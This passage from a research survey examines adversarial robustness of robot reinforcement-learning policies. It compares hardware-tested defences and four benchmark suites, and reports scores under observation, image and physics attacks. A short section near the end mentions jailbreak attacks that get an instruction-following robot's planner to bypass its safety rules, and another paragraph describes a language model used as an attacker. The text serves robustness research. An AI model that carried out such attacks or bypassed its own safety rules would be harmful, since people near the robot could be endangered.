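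The newer method raises both scores, so making an agent more robust does not always lower its nominal return. Part of the reason is that when an update meant to improve nominal return would reduce the return under attack, the method removes the conflicting part. Without this step, its nominal return on HalfCheetah falls from 12,088 to 10,458. Some of the improvement may come from more varied practice, because adding random noise to the commands during training also raised nominal return, to 11,167. Even the best-defended agent still loses about three-quarters of its return under attack.

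### Which defences have reached hardware?

The table covers defences against false observations and separates tests of a defended robot in ordinary use from tests under attack.

| Defence | Physical robot in ordinary use | Physical robot under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired ANYmal controller | better than before on slippery and soft surfaces | stayed up |
| Unitree G1 policies trained against an attacker | tested | attacker removed before the tests |
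| Gesture network trained on altered images | unchanged at one step, much worse at two | not tested |
| Driving network with a guarantee | completed 5, 4 and 0 of 7 scenarios as the guarantee became stricter | not tested |

SA regularisation, RADIAL, WocaR-RL, ATLA and the smoothing methods CROP, S-DQN and S-PPO are missing because the papers that introduced them report only simulated tasks. Other groups may have tried some of these defences on robots, but the scores that researchers usually compare come from Atari and MuJoCo. The survey by Li and colleagues labels a few defences as tested on a physical robot or in the "real world", but readers can't tell from the label whether anyone attacked the robot.

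## Do newer benchmark suites remove these weaknesses?

Newer suites cover more tasks and more kinds of disturbance than the usual tests on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but most of their published experiments lack an attacker that adapts to the defence. None of the four suites below bases its limits on measurements from a real machine or repeats any test on hardware.

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Real-World RL suite, which reproduces problems found in working machines, such as delays and broken sensors. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) standardised tests with altered masses and friction. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combined over sixty tasks with disturbances at every point in the loop between agent and environment. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues,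 2026) attacked the camera images of Dreamer agents, which learn a model of their environment and train on episodes generated by it.

| Suite | Disturbances available | How the experiments choose them | Tasks | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL | delays, noise, broken sensors, altered bodies | at random or in fixed amounts | 4 | 2 |
| RRLS | masses, friction, forces on the body | every point on a grid of masses and friction | 6, of which 5 in the comparison | 5 |
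| Robust-Gymnasium | observations, rewards, actions, physics, surroundings | mostly at random | over 60, of which about 7 in the experiments | 10 |
| ARB4WM | camera images | from the agent's weights | 20 | 4 agents, 3 image filters |

### Delays and broken sensors

The Real-World RL suite includes faults that the standard perturbation budget excludes. A sensor can freeze at its last value or drop out and send a default value, and observations or actions can arrive up to 20 steps late. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, five times each on a cart with a pole, a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. Frozen and dropped sensors significantly reduced performance. Late rewards did much less harm, and returns fell significantly only when the delay reached 100 steps.

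In most of these tests, the agent trained with the fault present, so the scores show whether an agent can learn despite a fault, not whether a trained policy can handle an unexpected one. When the researchers altered the robots' bodies after training, many of the D4PG policies failed completely.

Some of the alterations are far from what an engineer would expect. The hardest setting makes the quadruped's shins up to eight times their standard length. The humanoid's standard joint damping is 0.1, but its easiest setting varies the damping between 0.6 and 0.8, so the agent never trains with the standard body.

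### Trying every combination of mass and friction

RRLS partly solves the problem that an attack may have failed only because it was weak. Its hardest Hopper test varies the friction, the torso mass and the thigh mass, and keeps them fixed during each episode. With ten values for each, a researcher can run the policy on all 1,000 combinations. If the return changes smoothly between neighbouring combinations, the lowest result is close to the true worst case. This method doesn't work for physics that changes during an episode, because an attacker who could choose among the same 1,000 combinations at each of 1,000 steps would have 10 to the power of 3,000 possible sequences.

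Zouitine and colleagues trained each method ten times per task, for 5 million steps. M2TD3 trains the policy together with an adversary that picks the physics, while NR-MDP trains it against altered motor commands. The scores below are averages over five tasks, scaled so that ordinary TD3 training scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Training | Worst combination | Average over combinations |
|---|---|---|
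| Ordinary TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomisation did best on average and M2TD3 did best in the worst case. NR-MDP did worse than ordinary training on both measures, which fits the earlier evidence that a defence helps most against the kind of disturbance used in training. The results for individual tasks are less certain. On the humanoid stand-up task, M2TD3's worst-case score was 1.0 with a spread of 3.32, and Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that such variation prevents firm conclusions. They also write that RARL beat domain randomisation in the worst case on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but their table shows the opposite for all three.

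The test ranges come from the 2022 paper that introduced M2TD3, so M2TD3, which did best in the worst case, had the advantage of ranges its own inventors chose. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses the same ranges for Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Shared ranges make results comparable, but these ranges have little to do with real robots. The tests that vary Hopper's torso mass use a range of 0.1 to 3.0, which excludes the standard mass of 3.53. HalfCheetah's friction rises to as much as ten times its standard value.

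### Why more random noise doesn't amount to an attacker

Robust-Gymnasium has the widest choice of tasks, including robot arms, dexterous hands and groups of agents that control one body together. Researchers can connect any attacker to it, including a learned one, but Gu and colleagues mostly used random noise. On HalfCheetah they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions, which they labelled an "adversary attack" in a caption. PPO's return fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the agent had trained without it. The paper presents the results as curves, without a table of scores.

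The comparison of defences also omits the kind of attack that one of them, ATLA, was designed to withstand. ATLA trains a policy against a learned attacker that falsifies the policy's observations. Gu and colleagues tested it on opening a door and lifting an object, where the position of the door or the colour of the object changed but no attacker falsified the observations. RSC coped best with these changes. Two of the suite's creators had helped to develop RSC, which is designed for features that change together, as they did in both tasks.

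In one experiment, Gu and colleagues used a language model as the attacker. The model received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for a PPO agent controlling Ant. This lowered the return more than uniform noise from the same range did. But the language model had no training against this agent, and Gu and colleagues didn't compare it with a learned attacker such as SA-RL, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack comes close to the worst case.

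Adding random tests can't close this gap, because random changes to many inputs largely cancel while an attacker's add up. For example, a 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers. If each number moves up or down by ε at random, a weighted sum of them, with weights of equal size, typically shifts by 1/√12,288, or less than 1%, of what an attacker with the same ε could achieve. Even the most harmful of a million images changed at random in this way would typically produce less than 5% of the attacker's shift.

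ARB4WM measures this difference on trained agents. Its attacker knows the agent's weights and changes every pixel by up to ε. The table gives the scores of R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents on average. Ten of the tasks are robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, and ten are from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses MuJoCo. Each score is based on the area under the curve of return against ε. RoAd-RL divides this area by the agent's own return, but ARB4WM divides it by a fixed maximum, so a weak agent can't distort the scale.

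| Change to the images | MetaWorld | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Random noise | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Attack that changes the action probabilities most | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Attack that makes the choice of action more random | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Attack that lowers the agent's estimate of its future reward | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Attack that shifts the agent's internal state | 0.60 | 0.39 |
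| Attack that makes the image contradict the agent's prediction | 0.65 | 0.42 |

On the Control Suite, random noise lowered the agent's score by 12%, while the most damaging attack lowered it by 62%. The paper's overall averages obscure this difference because they count random noise as one of six attacks. Without random noise, R2-Dreamer's average on the Control Suite falls from 0.45 to 0.38.

Using several attacks was also worthwhile. Across the 80 pairs of agent and task, lowering the estimate of future reward did the most damage in 32 cases, and making the actions more random did the most in 28. Testing only the attack that changes the action probabilities would have missed the worst result in 68 cases. That attack and the one on the internal state may be weaker than they could be, because the procedure as printed starts from the unaltered image, where the difference it tries to increase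 is zero and gives no direction to follow. Random sampling inside the agent may have provided a direction, but a random starting point would have been safer.

ARB4WM's tests of attack timing can't establish how many attacked frames are harmless, because the attacker followed a fixed schedule. On four tasks, R2-Dreamer's average score was 0.58 when the attacker altered every frame, 0.77 when it altered every second frame and 0.94 when it altered every fourth. Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that frequent clean images let the agent recover. But in Lin and colleagues' Atari experiments, an attacker that chose when to attack did as much damage by attacking a quarter of the steps as by attacking all of them. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

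### Five questions for each suite

The table applies the same five questions to each suite's published experiments.

| Question | Real-World RL | RRLS | Robust-Gymnasium | ARB4WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the limits come from physical measurements? | no | no, from earlier papers | no | no |
| Does an attacker train against each defence? | no attacker | no, but a grid covers fixed physics | no | partly: it recomputes the attack for each image filter |
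| Is there a controller that ignores its sensors? | no | no | no | no |
| Do the tests cover several training runs? | yes, 5 | yes, 10 | number not given in the main text | no, 20 test runs per agent |
| Does any test use hardware? | no | no | no | no |

ARB4WM comes closest on the second question. Its three defences are JPEG compression, added noise and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Compression and the median filter recovered part of the lost return, but less when the attacker took the filter into account. RoAd-RL did not include this check. But Zhang, Tan and colleagues didn't test agents trained to resist attacks, so their results are weak evidence about defences such as SA regularisation. Their perturbation budgets ranged from small values to 0.12 or more. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, 0.12 is about 31 steps per pixel,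 compared with one in the standard Atari test.

The wider choice of tasks in newer suites helps with a problem that the third question leaves open. On Hopper, a controller that repeats a fixed rhythm earns a fair return without any sensor input. A robot arm that has to reach a target in a new place each time can't succeed reliably that way, so a high score under attack is better evidence that the agent still gets useful information from its sensors. Researchers should still run the open-loop controller, since some manipulation tasks may need only one well-chosen movement.

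Shared software also makes it easier to test every defence under the same conditions, but only if many groups use it. Schott and colleagues describe RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as young libraries with limited adoption.

### Robots that follow instructions

None of the methods compared in these four suites takes written or spoken instructions. A policy that does can also be attacked through those instructions. Li and colleagues describe jailbreak attacks, in which an attacker gets a robot's planner to bypass its safety rules and carry out prohibited actions. Small changes to pixels or joint readings don't test for this. A suite for robots that take instructions would need to include harmful and misleading instructions as well as altered images. It would also have to record whether the robot did something dangerous, because a robot can complete its task and still break a safety rule.

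Yang and colleagues, using a printed sphere, and Liu, Lin and colleagues, using patches, tested robot arms that receive both images and instructions, but they attacked only what the camera sees. Judged by the five questions, the sphere test is stronger than any of the four suites in that its attacker adapted to each pair of model and task, and the researchers repeated part of the test on a physical robot. Like the suites, it lacks a simple baseline, which here would be a plain sphere.

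### What realism would cost

Even in simulation, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues left out PPO and SAC because they judged that thousands of additional experiments would use too much energy for what they might reveal. Each of their training runs lasted 30,000 episodes. If an episode took 20 seconds on a physical robot, one run would take about a week of continuous operation. Testing two algorithms on four tasks, with five runs each, would take about nine months of robot time for one setting of one fault.

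The robot's motors would also wear and its joints would loosen during those months, so the last agent would face a different machine from the first. A simulator can give every agent exactly the same body, or produce the grid's 1,000 versions of Hopper, which would be impractical to build as physical robots. That precision makes comparisons between defences fair, but it also removes the wear, delays and uneven floors that a working robot has to cope with.

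Benchmark suites could become somewhat more realistic without a full set of hardware trials. A suite could base the attacker's limits on measured sensor errors, as Shi and colleagues did for ANYmal, and publish these limits for several common robots. Researchers could run thousands of simulated attacks within those limits and repeat only a few on hardware. The measurements would have to cover slippery and uneven ground as well as flat laboratory floors.
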